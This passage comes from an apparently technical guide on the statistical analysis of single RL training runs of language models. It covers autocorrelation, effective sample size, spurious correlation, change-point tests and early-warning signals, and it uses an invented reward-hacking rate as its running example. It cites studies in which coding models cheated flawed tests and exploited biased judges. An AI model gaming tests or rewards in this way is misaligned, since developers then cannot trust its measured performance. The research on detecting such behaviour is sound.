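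In the simplest model of autocorrelation, called first-order, each value depends on the past only through the value just before it. The correlation then falls by the same factor at every step, so $\rho_k = \rho^k$. In a long series, the factor $1-k/n$ is close to 1 wherever $\rho^k$ is large enough to matter, and the bracket becomes

$$1 + 2(\rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \cdots) = 1 + \frac{2\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

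The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

In the invented example, $n$ is 50 and $\rho$ is 0.9. The bracket is 19, so the 50 checkpoints are worth about 2.6 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.17 points to $1.2/\sqrt{2.6} = 0.74$ points.

Fifty checkpoints are a fairly short series at this level of correlation. The exact formula gives an effective sample size of 3.2 and a standard error of 0.67. But the measured standard deviation of 1.2 is probably too low, because a short, slowly moving series covers only part of its usual range. Using the exact formula and correcting for the low standard deviation gives a standard error of about 0.79, so 0.74 is a reasonable figure between the two.

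The result depends heavily on $\rho$:

| Correlation between neighbours | Effective sample size of 50 checkpoints | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.6 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 2.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.06 |

A correlation estimated from 50 checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.06 and tends to come out too low, so the data can't distinguish these rows with much confidence.

The first-order model can also be wrong. It overstates the effective sample size when scores contain independent evaluation noise, because the noise lowers the correlation between neighbouring scores without making the slow movement any faster. Suppose slow movement with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours makes up 70% of the variance and independent evaluation noise makes up the rest. Neighbouring scores then have a correlation of 0.67, and the first-order formula gives an effective sample size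 of about 10. The exact formula, which uses the correlations at all lags, gives about 3.

A developer can avoid the first-order model by estimating the correlation at each lag and adding up the estimates, but the sum has to stop before the last lag. Deviations from the sample mean add to zero, so the usual estimates of $\rho_k$ over all lags sum to −½, and the simple bracket $1 + 2\sum\rho_k$ would be zero for any data. *AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments* (2026), which simulates the atmospheres of giant stars, stops at the first lag that exceeds five times the current value of the bracket. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) also sets negative estimates to zero, because in short series they are often noise and would make the result look more precise. *Direct comparisons of European primary and secondary frequency standards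 via satellite techniques* (2019) notes that an estimate built from measured correlations is still biased, but less so than one that ignores them.

*AGB Atmospheres in Binary Environments*, the paper on star simulations, treats its estimate as unreliable if the series is shorter than 50 times the bracket. With a bracket of 19, the developer would need at least 950 checkpoints but has 50.

### Too few observations for a normal interval

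The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the developer knows the standard error. In the invented example, the developer has to estimate both $\sigma$ and $\rho$ from the same 50 checkpoints. If the signal happened to stay on one side of its usual range throughout those checkpoints, the mean would be wrong and the scatter would look too small, so the interval would be too narrow. The formula gives an interval of 4.6% to 7.4%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the run's level is below the 8% limit.

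Student's t-distribution widens an interval to allow for error in the estimated standard deviation. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (Scandurra, Alexias and de Villiers, 2025) applies it to fluid simulations, using the effective sample size minus one as the degrees of freedom. With 1.6 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is about 5.4 and the interval runs from 2% to 10%, so the 8% limit is now well inside it.

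The ends of this interval are only approximate, because the t-distribution assumes independent observations and replacing $n$ with $n_{\text{eff}}$ is a rule of thumb. Using the exact effective sample size of 3.2 gives an interval of 3.4% to 8.6%. With either interval, we can't conclude from the checkpoints that the run was fluctuating around a level below 8%.

Some methods give no answer in this situation. *SiZer for time series* (2007), which looks for real features in noisy curves, does not test where the effective sample size is below 5. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) describes a series as essentially a single observation when its autocorrelation approaches 1. For the invented run, it may be most useful to report the plot, mean, range and effective sample size, with a wide interval marked as approximate.

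### Why neighbouring checkpoints are alike

Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it, and training changes those weights only slightly at each step. Yang and colleagues, for instance, used a learning rate of one millionth. A checkpoint that hacks more than usual will therefore tend to be followed by another that does, unless something quickly pushes the hacking rate back towards its average.

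The optimiser, the algorithm that turns each batch's results into weight changes, can add to this. AdamW, the most common choice, keeps a running average of past updates, called momentum. At a typical setting, an old update's contribution to that average falls by 10% per step, halving about every seven steps. Momentum therefore correlates successive values of a signal measured at every step, but it has almost no direct effect on checkpoints 100 steps apart.

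Repeated test prompts raise the measured autocorrelation through the part of the prompt error that changes slowly, as the model gets better at some prompts than others. The constant part has no effect, because it cancels when the developer subtracts the run's mean. Signals computed on the training prompts can also show a cycle each time the run passes through the same data.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how steadily a model changes during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*). They fitted a straight line to each weight's values across a run's saved checkpoints. For more than 70% of the weights, the line explained over 70% of the variation (an R² above 0.7). They also tracked the log-probability that later checkpoints gave to each token in a fixed set of reasoning texts written by the starting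 model. These log-probabilities changed nearly linearly too, with R² mostly around 0.8. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

An R² of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because a straight line fitted to a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last, has an average R² of about 0.44. In the study, ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the same model gave values around 0.4, about the same as a random walk. The reinforcement learning runs were well above this, which suggests that their weights kept moving in a consistent direction.

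Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested whether small updates or momentum caused the straight paths. Raising the learning rate tenfold made training less stable but left R² above 0.7, and so did replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent, which has no momentum. Small updates therefore explain why neighbouring checkpoints are close together, but not why the path is so straight. They attribute the straightness to noisy rewards, which they say cancel out everything except the most frequent patterns and leave one steady direction. Adding noise to supervised training raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. This only partly supports their explanation, because 0.58 is still well below the values in reinforcement learning and came from a different kind of training.

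A hacking rate that looks flat may not stay at that level, because the model's weights can still be moving in the same direction. The finding doesn't give the autocorrelation of the hacking rate, however, because log-probabilities on fixed texts contain no sampling noise, and a small steady change in them can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

### Intervals from smoothed curves

Training dashboards often show a smoothed curve by default. A common method replaces each value with a mixture of the previous smoothed value and the new measurement:

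$$z_t = \alpha z_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)y_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, each smoothed value is 90% of the previous smoothed value plus 10% of the new measurement. If the original measurements are independent, neighbouring smoothed values have a correlation of 0.9, which comes entirely from the plotting software's smoothing. Their variance also falls to $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$, or 1/19, of the original.

Suppose 50 independent measurements have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the correct standard error is 0.17. Smoothing reduces the standard deviation to about 0.28. Someone who divides this smaller value by $\sqrt{50}$ gets a standard error of 0.04, less than a quarter of the correct one.

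Correcting for autocorrelation fixes this in a long series, because smoothing divides both the variance and the effective sample size by 19, leaving their ratio unchanged. In a short series the correction is unreliable for the reasons above, and the starting value of the smoothed curve can affect many later points. It is safer to compute intervals from the raw measurements and use the smoothed curve only for display.

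### Batch means, Newey–West errors and the block bootstrap

Three standard methods estimate the error of the mean of correlated samples without assuming first-order autocorrelation. Each requires choosing how far the correlation extends.

*Batch means* is the easiest to explain. The developer cuts the series into $B$ consecutive batches of equal length, averages each batch and treats the averages as independent observations. The standard error is the standard deviation of the batch averages divided by $\sqrt{B}$, and the interval uses a t-distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom. Each batch has to be much longer than the span over which values in the series are correlated, or the batch averages will be correlated too.

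The invented run is too short for this method. With five batches of 10 checkpoints, the averages of neighbouring batches would have a correlation of about 0.5, and the estimated standard error would typically be about 60% of the true value. With two batches of 25, the correlation would still be 0.25, and a 95% interval would have to extend 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean because there is only one degree of freedom.

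*Newey–West errors* estimate the covariances directly. Let $\hat\gamma_k$ be the measured covariance between checkpoints $k$ places apart. The developer picks a maximum lag $L$ and computes

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1 - \frac{k}{L+1}\right)\hat\gamma_k\right]$$

The weights fall steadily with distance, which limits the influence of poorly measured covariances and keeps the variance estimate from being negative. Statistical software often sets $L$ from the length of the series alone. A common rule is $4(n/100)^{2/9}$ rounded down, which gives a lag of 3 for 50 checkpoints. With that lag, the bracket in the invented run is only 3.5 times $\hat\gamma_0$ when it should be 15 to 19 times, and the standard error is 0.32 points. A longer lag would include more of the correlation, but only 30 pairs of checkpoints are available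 to estimate the covariance at lag 20.

The *block bootstrap* builds artificial series from pieces of the real one. The developer picks a block length, draws blocks of consecutive checkpoints at random with replacement, joins them until the new series is as long as the original, and records its mean. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these means forms the interval. Blocks preserve the correlation inside them but break it at the joins, so they too must be long compared with the span over which checkpoints are correlated. A variant called the stationary bootstrap draws blocks of random length.

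The ordinary bootstrap draws single checkpoints instead of blocks, which destroys the correlation between them and gives badly wrong error estimates. *Stationary Bootstrap* (2021) compared the two methods on simulated magnetisation, a correlated series from physics. The ordinary bootstrap's squared standard error was off by a factor of about ten, and its 68% intervals contained the true value far less than 68% of the time. The paper also mentions spacing the samples far enough apart to be nearly independent, which leaves fewer of them.

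In the invented run, the correlation takes 22 checkpoints to fall below 0.1. Only about two blocks of that length fit into the series, so every artificial series would rearrange the same two or three pieces. These series could never include a high or low period that the run happened not to have.

| Method applied to the invented run | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checkpoints | 0.17 | 5.7% to 6.3% |
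| Newey–West with a lag of 3 | 0.32 | 5.4% to 6.6% |
| First-order correction, normal multiplier | 0.74 | 4.6% to 7.4% |
| First-order correction, t multiplier | 0.74 | 2.0% to 10.0% |

The methods work much better on signals recorded at every step, such as reward or entropy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that entropy stays level for 8,000 steps and that first-order autocorrelation reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 40, to 200. The developer could use 20 batches of 400 steps. The automatic Newey–West rule still fails, because it gives a lag of 10 and a standard error less than half the right size. A lag of 400 captures about 95% of the variance. The developer should choose the lag or block length based on how long the correlation lasts, then try doubling it. If the interval widens noticeably, the first choice was too short.

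None of these methods works on a drifting series, because there is no fixed level to estimate. Scandurra and colleagues therefore fit a straight line and check that its total rise or fall over the stretch stays within a set tolerance. This check catches only large drifts, because a slowly wandering series can look flat or sloped by chance. Trends need a separate analysis. The developer should also use a rule to set where the stretch starts, because picking the part that looks flattest favors small scatter and makes the interval too narrow.

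### Why saving more checkpoints adds little

A developer might hope to fix the shortage by saving checkpoints more often. Suppose the invented run had 100 checkpoints over the same stretch instead of 50. The correlation between neighbours would rise from 0.9 to $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, and the effective sample size would be

$$100 \times \frac{1 - \sqrt{0.9}}{1 + \sqrt{0.9}} \approx 2.6$$

which is the same as before. With 500 checkpoints it would still be 2.6. The extra checkpoints fill in the path between points the developer had already measured.

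A longer plateau would narrow the interval. Doubling its length would double the effective sample size to about 5.3. Reaching the textbook calculation's standard error of 0.17 would take a plateau 19 times as long as the original, if the signal stayed level throughout.

Discarding checkpoints also loses little information. Keeping every fifth one leaves 10, with a correlation of 0.59 and an effective sample size of 2.6. This can save money on testing, which the developer could spend on more prompts at each remaining checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints are useful when evaluation noise is large, because testing each one with new prompts or answers averages out some of the noise. They are also useful when the developer needs to know when something happened.

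### What the corrected interval covers

The corrected interval is for the level around which the run was fluctuating during this stretch, meaning the average it would have settled at if it had continued for much longer under the same conditions. The developer knows the average over the stretch itself much more precisely. Suppose the developer tested every checkpoint on the same 1,000 prompts, with 16 attempts at each, and that hacking rates differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points. Sampling error is then about 0.15 points per checkpoint and 0.02 points for the mean of all 50, so on those prompts the models saved during this stretch hacked in about 6.0% of attempts on average.

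Extending the claim from those prompts to coding tasks of the same kind adds the shared prompt error. With the invented spread of 15 points, this is $15/\sqrt{1000} = 0.47$ points. It combines with the 0.74 points from fluctuation to give

$$\sqrt{0.74^2 + 0.47^2} \approx 0.88 \text{ points}$$

Neither figure includes the run effect, so a replicate run could settle outside the widest of these intervals even if the calculation is correct.

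## Judge trends, jumps and alarms within the run

An interval for a signal's level makes sense only if the signal stays around a constant level. The hacking rate in the invented run looks flat late in training, but reward climbs and entropy falls for much of a run. The developer's questions are also about change, such as whether a new checker caused a jump in hacking or whether falling entropy could have been used to predict it.

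### Signals with no fixed level

The simplest drifting series is a random walk:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + a_t$$

Each $a_t$ is an independent random step with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Nothing pulls the series back toward a fixed level after it moves. If the series starts at zero, the mean of its first $n$ values has a variance of about $ns^2/3$. Quadrupling the number of checkpoints therefore doubles the standard deviation of the mean, whereas on a long, true plateau it would halve it.

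Real training signals are rarely pure random walks. A hacking rate has to stay between 0 and 1, and many signals drift in a consistent direction because the model is learning. But the average of a drifting signal still depends on which stretch of the run it covers.

### Unrelated signals that correlate

Two signals that drift during the same run often correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Each stays above or below its average for long periods, so 50 checkpoints provide only a few independent observations of whether the two move together.

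Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how badly this distorts a standard test. They generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and fitted a straight line to predict one from the other. In 100 simulations, the relationship was "significant" at the 5% level about three quarters of the time. The absolute value of the test statistic averaged 4.5, when it should have averaged 0.8. They estimated that significance would require a value of 11.2 instead of the usual 2. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, a joint test was significant in 96% of simulations, and the predictors appeared to explain 59% of the variation on average.

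The problem is milder for signals that do return to a level, but it doesn't go away. For two unrelated series with first-order autocorrelations $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, Granger and Newbold quote an approximate formula for the variance of their correlation $r$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho_x\rho_y}{1-\rho_x\rho_y}$$

If two unrelated signals each have an autocorrelation of 0.9, their sample correlation $r$ over 50 checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.14 for independent observations. The textbook test treats any correlation beyond about 0.28 as significant, so it would give a false positive roughly half the time.

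A useful first check on the claim that falling entropy predicts reward hacking is whether entropy predicts hacking any better than the step number does. Entropy does fall in some runs. *What Broke & Why* describes the first version of a search agent, in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. If entropy fell by a similar amount in the invented run while hacking climbed from zero to its plateau of 6%, the correlation between the two across those checkpoints would be close to −1. But hacking would correlate just as strongly with the number of training prompts the model had not yet seen, or with anything else that fell throughout.

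Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, make a more careful claim of this kind. They trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests that the models could cheat. At each checkpoint they scored how well the model judged whether a solution was correct, predicted whether the flawed tests would accept it, and reasoned about exploits. These scores rose before hacking became frequent, and across checkpoints they correlated with misaligned behaviour on unrelated tasks. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a shared upward trend could produce it. The paper's stronger evidence is that removing the directions matching these scores from the model's internal activations reduced hacking while largely preserving coding accuracy, which a shared trend can't explain.

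### Levels and differences

The usual remedy for spurious correlation is to analyse differences, the changes from each checkpoint to the next. The differences of a random walk are independent, so standard tests work on them. When Granger and Newbold repeated their simulations with differences, the rate of false findings fell to between 2% and 10%.

Other simulations added independent noise to the random walks, which makes them resemble checkpoint scores with evaluation noise. Analysing the levels gave false findings in 64% to 90% of these simulations, and analysing the differences between consecutive values gave them in 7% to 13%. Differencing worked less well with the added noise because one unusually high score produces a rise followed by a fall, which makes neighbouring differences negatively correlated.

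To test the entropy claim, the developer can difference both series and check whether hacking rose more than usual after entropy fell unusually steeply. If this happened repeatedly, it is evidence of a link within the run that doesn't depend on the shared trend.

But differencing discards most of the information about slow movement. In an invented example, hacking rises by 0.1 points per checkpoint and each score has an evaluation error of 0.75 points. Over 50 checkpoints the rise is almost 5 points, which is obvious on a plot, but each difference contains 0.1 points of trend and about 1.06 points of noise. Averaging the differences is an inefficient way to estimate the trend, because the average is just the last score minus the first, divided by 49, and the 48 scores in between cancel out. If entropy affects hacking only gradually, over hundreds of steps, differences between neighbouring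 checkpoints could easily miss the effect. Differences over longer intervals would be more sensitive, but there are fewer of them.

Granger and Newbold therefore recommend fitting both versions and interpreting them together, and they say differencing is not a universal solution. In one example, which they admit is extreme, a model of British consumer spending from 1947 to 1962 had an adjusted R² of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in differences. This shows that the close fit in levels came almost entirely from the trend, though it doesn't prove the variables are unrelated.

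### Before-and-after comparisons

Developers often change something during a run and compare the signal before and after. Suppose the developer in the invented example tightened the checker halfway through the plateau, and this had no effect. A standard test would compare the mean of the first 25 checkpoints with the mean of the last 25. If neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, the two means typically differ by 0.86 standard deviations of the signal, but the test's standard error is only about 0.21 standard deviations. The test would therefore give a false positive about 60% of the time.

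Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, found the same problem in economics. They took the wages of American women in 50 states from 1979 to 1999 and invented laws. For each law, they randomly picked a year between 1985 and 1995 and 25 states to be "affected". They then compared the change in wages in those states with the change in the rest, as economists do for real laws, and repeated this at least 200 times. A test at the 5% level should find an effect of an invented law 5% of the time, but it found one about 45% of the time, even after they corrected for correlation among women in the same state and year.

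In simulated data with first-order autocorrelation, the rate of false findings rose with the correlation between neighbouring years:

| Correlation between neighbouring years | False findings at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 37% |

These series were 21 years long. With 50 years and a correlation of 0.8, the rate was about 50%, so longer series made the error worse.

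Correcting the standard errors with an estimate of the first-order autocorrelation still gave false findings 24% of the time on the wage data. One reason is that short series bias the estimate downward. In simulations with a true autocorrelation of 0.8, the average estimate was 0.62. The first-order model may also be wrong. When Bertrand and colleagues simulated a slowly changing series plus independent noise, the correction left the rate of false findings at about 39%. Checkpoint scores with evaluation noise have the same structure.

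A simpler remedy, which worked even with about ten states, is to average each state's data into one value before the law and one after, then treat the state as the unit of analysis. This method doesn't work for a single training run, which is like having one state and no unaffected states to compare it with.

The timing of the change also matters. When the imaginary laws switched on and off in ten randomly chosen years, the rate of false findings returned to 5%, because slow drift then affects both conditions about equally. A single switch puts all the early drift in one condition and all the late drift in the other.

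### Searching for a change point

Sometimes the developer doesn't know when a change happened, and a change-point test searches for the date. A common version adds up the deviations from the overall mean:

$$S_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k}(y_t - \bar{y})$$

If the level rose partway through, the early deviations are mostly negative and the later ones mostly positive. The sum $S_k$ therefore falls until the change and then climbs back to zero, so its lowest point is the likely change point. The test statistic is the largest absolute value of $S_k$ divided by $\hat\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation. For a long series of independent values with no change, the statistic exceeds 1.36 about 5% of the time. This threshold already accounts for the search over possible change points.

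The cumulative-sum test for a change point doesn't allow for autocorrelation. The sum of deviations from the mean, $S_k$, dips when the signal jumps upward, but it also dips when a slowly wandering signal stays below its mean for a while and then above it. In a long series, autocorrelation multiplies the typical size of $S_k$ by the same factor as the standard error of a mean, which is $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ when the correlation between successive checkpoints is 0.9. A test meant to give 5% false alarms would then find a change point in almost every long series. With only 50 checkpoints the inflation is smaller, but the test would still raise a false alarm well over half the time.

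The developer can correct the test by multiplying $\hat\sigma$ by the same factor. But a real jump also raises the estimated autocorrelation, because it makes neighbouring values look alike, so the correction can hide the jump. In the invented run, even a shift at a known date halfway through would have to be about 2 points to be distinguishable from ordinary fluctuations.

Abrupt jumps are easier to establish than trends. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints, the change from one checkpoint to the next has a standard deviation of $1.2\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} = 0.54$ points. A 3-point rise is more than five times that. Allowing for a search over all 49 intervals, any change above about 1.8 points would be unusual if the changes follow a bell curve. The developer could then check the log for a restart or a new software version at that step.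 Finding one would suggest a cause, though other things may have changed at the same time.

### Rising variance as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to predict sudden collapses from a system's fluctuations. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. Fluctuations then last longer and build up, so variance and autocorrelation rise. A developer might hope to see the same signs in entropy or reward before a run breaks down.

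The standard analysis computes the variance or autocorrelation in a window moving along the series, then uses Kendall's $\tau$ to measure whether that value tends to rise. This statistic compares every pair of windows and equals 1 if the later value is always higher, −1 if it is always lower and about 0 if there is no trend.

Sliding a 25-checkpoint window across 50 checkpoints gives 26 values, but neighbouring windows share 24 of their 25 checkpoints, and only the first and last have none in common. The textbook test for $\tau$ treats these values as independent and would call anything above about 0.27 significant. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, show a simulated stable system in which autocorrelation rose with a $\tau$ of 0.7 by chance. They also warn against shuffling the data to create a comparison, because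 that destroys the natural autocorrelation.

A valid test compares the observed trend with trends in simulated series that have no transition:

1. Choose the signal, the window, any smoothing and the statistic before looking for a warning.
2. Fit a model of a stable process to the observed series. Boettiger and Hastings used one that keeps returning to a fixed level, the continuous-time form of first-order autocorrelation.
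3. Simulate several hundred series from this model, with the same length and spacing as the real one. They used 500.
4. Apply the same smoothing and windows to every simulated series and compute $\tau$ for each.
5. Find the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value.
6. Simulate the same number of series from a model that does approach a transition, to see how often the method would detect one.

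The last step matters because a test that almost never detects a transition provides no reassurance when it raises no alarm. Boettiger and Hastings applied the procedure to a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record from before a glaciation. They compared rising variance with a method that fits the stable and deteriorating models to the data and compares the fits.

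| Data | Transitions detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Direct model comparison | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | Direct model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 points | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas, 16 points | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core, 121 points | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance did little better than chance on the two real data sets. The simulations favoured the warning signs, because the transitions came from exactly the kind of model the signs are based on.

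A healthy training run drifts as the model learns, so a stable process around a fixed level is often the wrong comparison, and the simulated series need to include ordinary learning. Variance can also rise simply because the measured rate changes. The evaluation variance of a hacking rate $p$, measured on $N$ independent attempts, is $p(1-p)/N$. If the rate rises from 1% to 6%, this variance becomes almost six times as large, even without a tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never undergo a critical transition.

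A collapse can also come without warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* that the usual signs can be absent even in fairly simple ecological models.

A detectable warning may still be of little use. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) showed that critical slowing down is expected in models of collapsing honeybee colonies, and they detected the expected trends in real hive temperatures. But the trends barely separated colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature separated them slightly better, but still poorly. By analogy, a developer should check that an elaborate warning statistic predicts failure better than the signal's level before relying on it.

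### Looking back from a collapse

People often find warning signs by examining cases that ended badly, which exaggerates how well the signs work. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows why, using populations simulated under constant conditions, so that nothing was pushing them towards a tipping point. Some still died out by chance. In the periods just before 266 of these collapses, rising variance and autocorrelation were more common than in the simulations as a whole.

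The selection produces this pattern because a population that collapses by chance has to move far from its usual size through a string of steps in the same direction. Such a string has high autocorrelation and high variance. Both really were high in those stretches, but at the time the populations were still more likely to recover than to collapse.

A developer who examines only failed runs makes the same mistake. The comparison has to include healthy runs and quiet stretches where the same sign appeared. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* makes this comparison for stock markets. Variability rose before every known crash in the study, but it also rose strongly seven times without a crash following.

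### Lead times and false alarms from one run

A single run can supply at most one lead time, the gap between an alarm and the first onset of hacking. Later surges in hacking aren't comparable, because the model has already learned how to hack. A lead time of 400 steps in one run doesn't show whether the next run's would be 50 or 2,000, or whether the alarm would come after the onset.

The measured onset of reward hacking in a run depends on how onset is defined. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against a judge with a known bias and defined onset using 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance. In one run, these definitions put onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443, with step 301 the most common result. An alarm at step 350 would count as a warning under some definitions and as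 too late under others. In other runs the range was only a few steps. These ranges come from changing the definition within a single run, so they don't show how onset varies between runs of the same recipe, which *SimHack* (2026) treats as a probability distribution.

Choosing the alarm threshold gives the analyst even more freedom when the signal moves steadily in one direction. If the entropy in *What Broke & Why* had fallen in a straight line, an alarm at 0.12 would have sounded at about step 144 and an alarm at 0.10 at about step 186. Someone who already knows when the trouble began can choose a threshold that gives almost any lead time. The developer therefore has to fix the threshold before the onset, or take it from another run.

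False alarms are just as hard to estimate. If the alarm stayed silent throughout the plateau of the invented run, the developer would have seen only roughly three quiet stretches, because the 50 checkpoints are equivalent to about three independent ones. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a false alarm in each stretch would then be 63%, the same bound as for three clean runs. The plateau also comes after onset, and the false-alarm rate before onset may be different.

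### Choosing the best of many signals

Large runs log dozens of signals, and after an incident people look for the one that moved first. Suppose none of 20 independent signals gives a real warning, but each has a 5% chance of appearing to. The chance that at least one appears to is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the test ignores autocorrelation and each signal's chance is 50%, the chance for just five signals is 97%. Trying several window lengths and thresholds for each signal makes an apparent warning even more likely.

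Real signals are correlated, so these figures are only a guide. The simulation test can account for both the correlation and the search. The developer simulates all the signals together, repeats the whole search in every simulated run and records the best result each time. The real best result then has to be stronger than most of the simulated ones. The simulated signals have to include those that the developer examined and dropped.

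A second run provides a cleaner test of the signal, because the developer can choose the signal and threshold on the first run and apply them unchanged to the second. Until that test is done, the signal is a hypothesis, and the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating ecological warning signs in general the same way.

### Truncation and entropy in ScaleRL

The ScaleRL study covers many large runs, which makes it an unusually good test case. Khatri and colleagues tracked truncation, which happens when an answer reaches the length limit before the model finishes. At a batch size of 768, they found that truncation rates of 10–15% typically destabilised training, after which performance got worse and didn't recover without intervention. They call high truncation rates a reliable warning signal of instability.

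| | Training became unstable | Training stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation reached 10–15% | An extended run of an older recipe, GRPO; the study's updated baseline | No count reported |
| Truncation stayed lower | No count reported | ScaleRL with 8 billion weights, below 5% for over 90% of training; with larger batches, up to about 7%; with a larger model, below 2% |

This evidence is better than a trend in one run because it compares several runs and the alarm is a simple level that developers can check directly. The study also suggests a mechanism, in which truncated answers reduce the number the update can use.

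But Khatri and colleagues don't say how many runs passed 10% and remained stable, and their word "typically" allows for some. If the two named runs were the only ones to pass it, two failures out of two would give a 95% lower bound of 22% on the probability of failure after an alarm. They also report no lead times, so truncation may rise too late to be a useful warning. Since the unstable runs used different recipes from the stable ones, something else in those recipes could have caused both the truncation and the instability. Some runs with another algorithm, GSPO, also diverged suddenly, and the study doesn't link those failures to truncation. Passing the threshold is a sensible reason to inspect a run, but the data don't give the probability that the run will fail.

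Entropy is a less reliable indicator of performance in the same study. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy followed nearly the same path, step for step, in both, yet the larger-batch run did much better on other mathematics tests at every stage. So entropy can track performance closely within each run without showing which run is better. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance rose predictably as entropy fell, but warns that a collapse in entropy limits further learning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings as conflicting, since some researchers improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy.

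That comparison concerns performance and does not show whether entropy predicts hacking. However, entropy declined overall in all of their experiments, including the stable runs, so an alarm triggered by falling entropy alone would have sounded in every one.

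## Forecast the rest of a run from its early part

A forecast is one of the few claims that a single run can properly test. The developer fits a curve to the scores of early checkpoints, extends it, and compares it with the scores of later checkpoints that were not used in the fit. If the later scores depart from the curve, the developer can conclude without a replicate run that the forecast has failed.

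### ScaleRL's forecast

Khatri and colleagues made forecasts of this kind for ScaleRL. The score they predicted was the pass rate, meaning the share of correct answers, in their tests every 100 steps on the 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted this curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, $R_C$ is the pass rate at that point and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve has an S shape, which is why it is called a sigmoid. Fitting it means finding three numbers:

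- The ceiling $A$ is the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- The exponent $B$ sets the steepness. A larger $B$ packs the gain into a narrower range of compute around the midpoint.

For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. They left out the first 1,500 hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because early scores often don't follow the later trend. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, an exponent of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. They continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the new scores stayed close to the extended curve. They also fitted a curve to a larger mixture-of-experts model's scores up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the scores well up to 45,000.

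Doubling the compute sounds like a demanding test, but most of the learning was already over at the cut-off. Putting the fitted values into the formula gives the share of the total gain that the run had made by 50,000 GPU-hours:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/50{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 0.93$$

By 100,000 GPU-hours the share is 0.98. Someone who had simply predicted that the pass rate would stay where it was at 50,000 would therefore have been wrong by 3 points at most. An earlier cut-off would have made the test much harder:

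| Cut-off (GPU-hours) | Share of the total gain already made | Largest possible error of a "no change" forecast for 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 56% | 27 points |
| 25,000 | 80% | 11 points |
| 50,000 | 93% | 3 points |

The errors are upper limits because they assume a starting pass rate of zero. A higher starting rate leaves less room for improvement, so the "no change" forecast is more accurate.

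### The choice of curve

Pretraining studies usually fit a power law, $R_C = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted both curves to the longest run, which levelled off near 0.65.

| Curve | GPU-hours used in the fit | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,500–50,000 | 1.0 |
| Power law | 5,000–50,000 | 0.74 |
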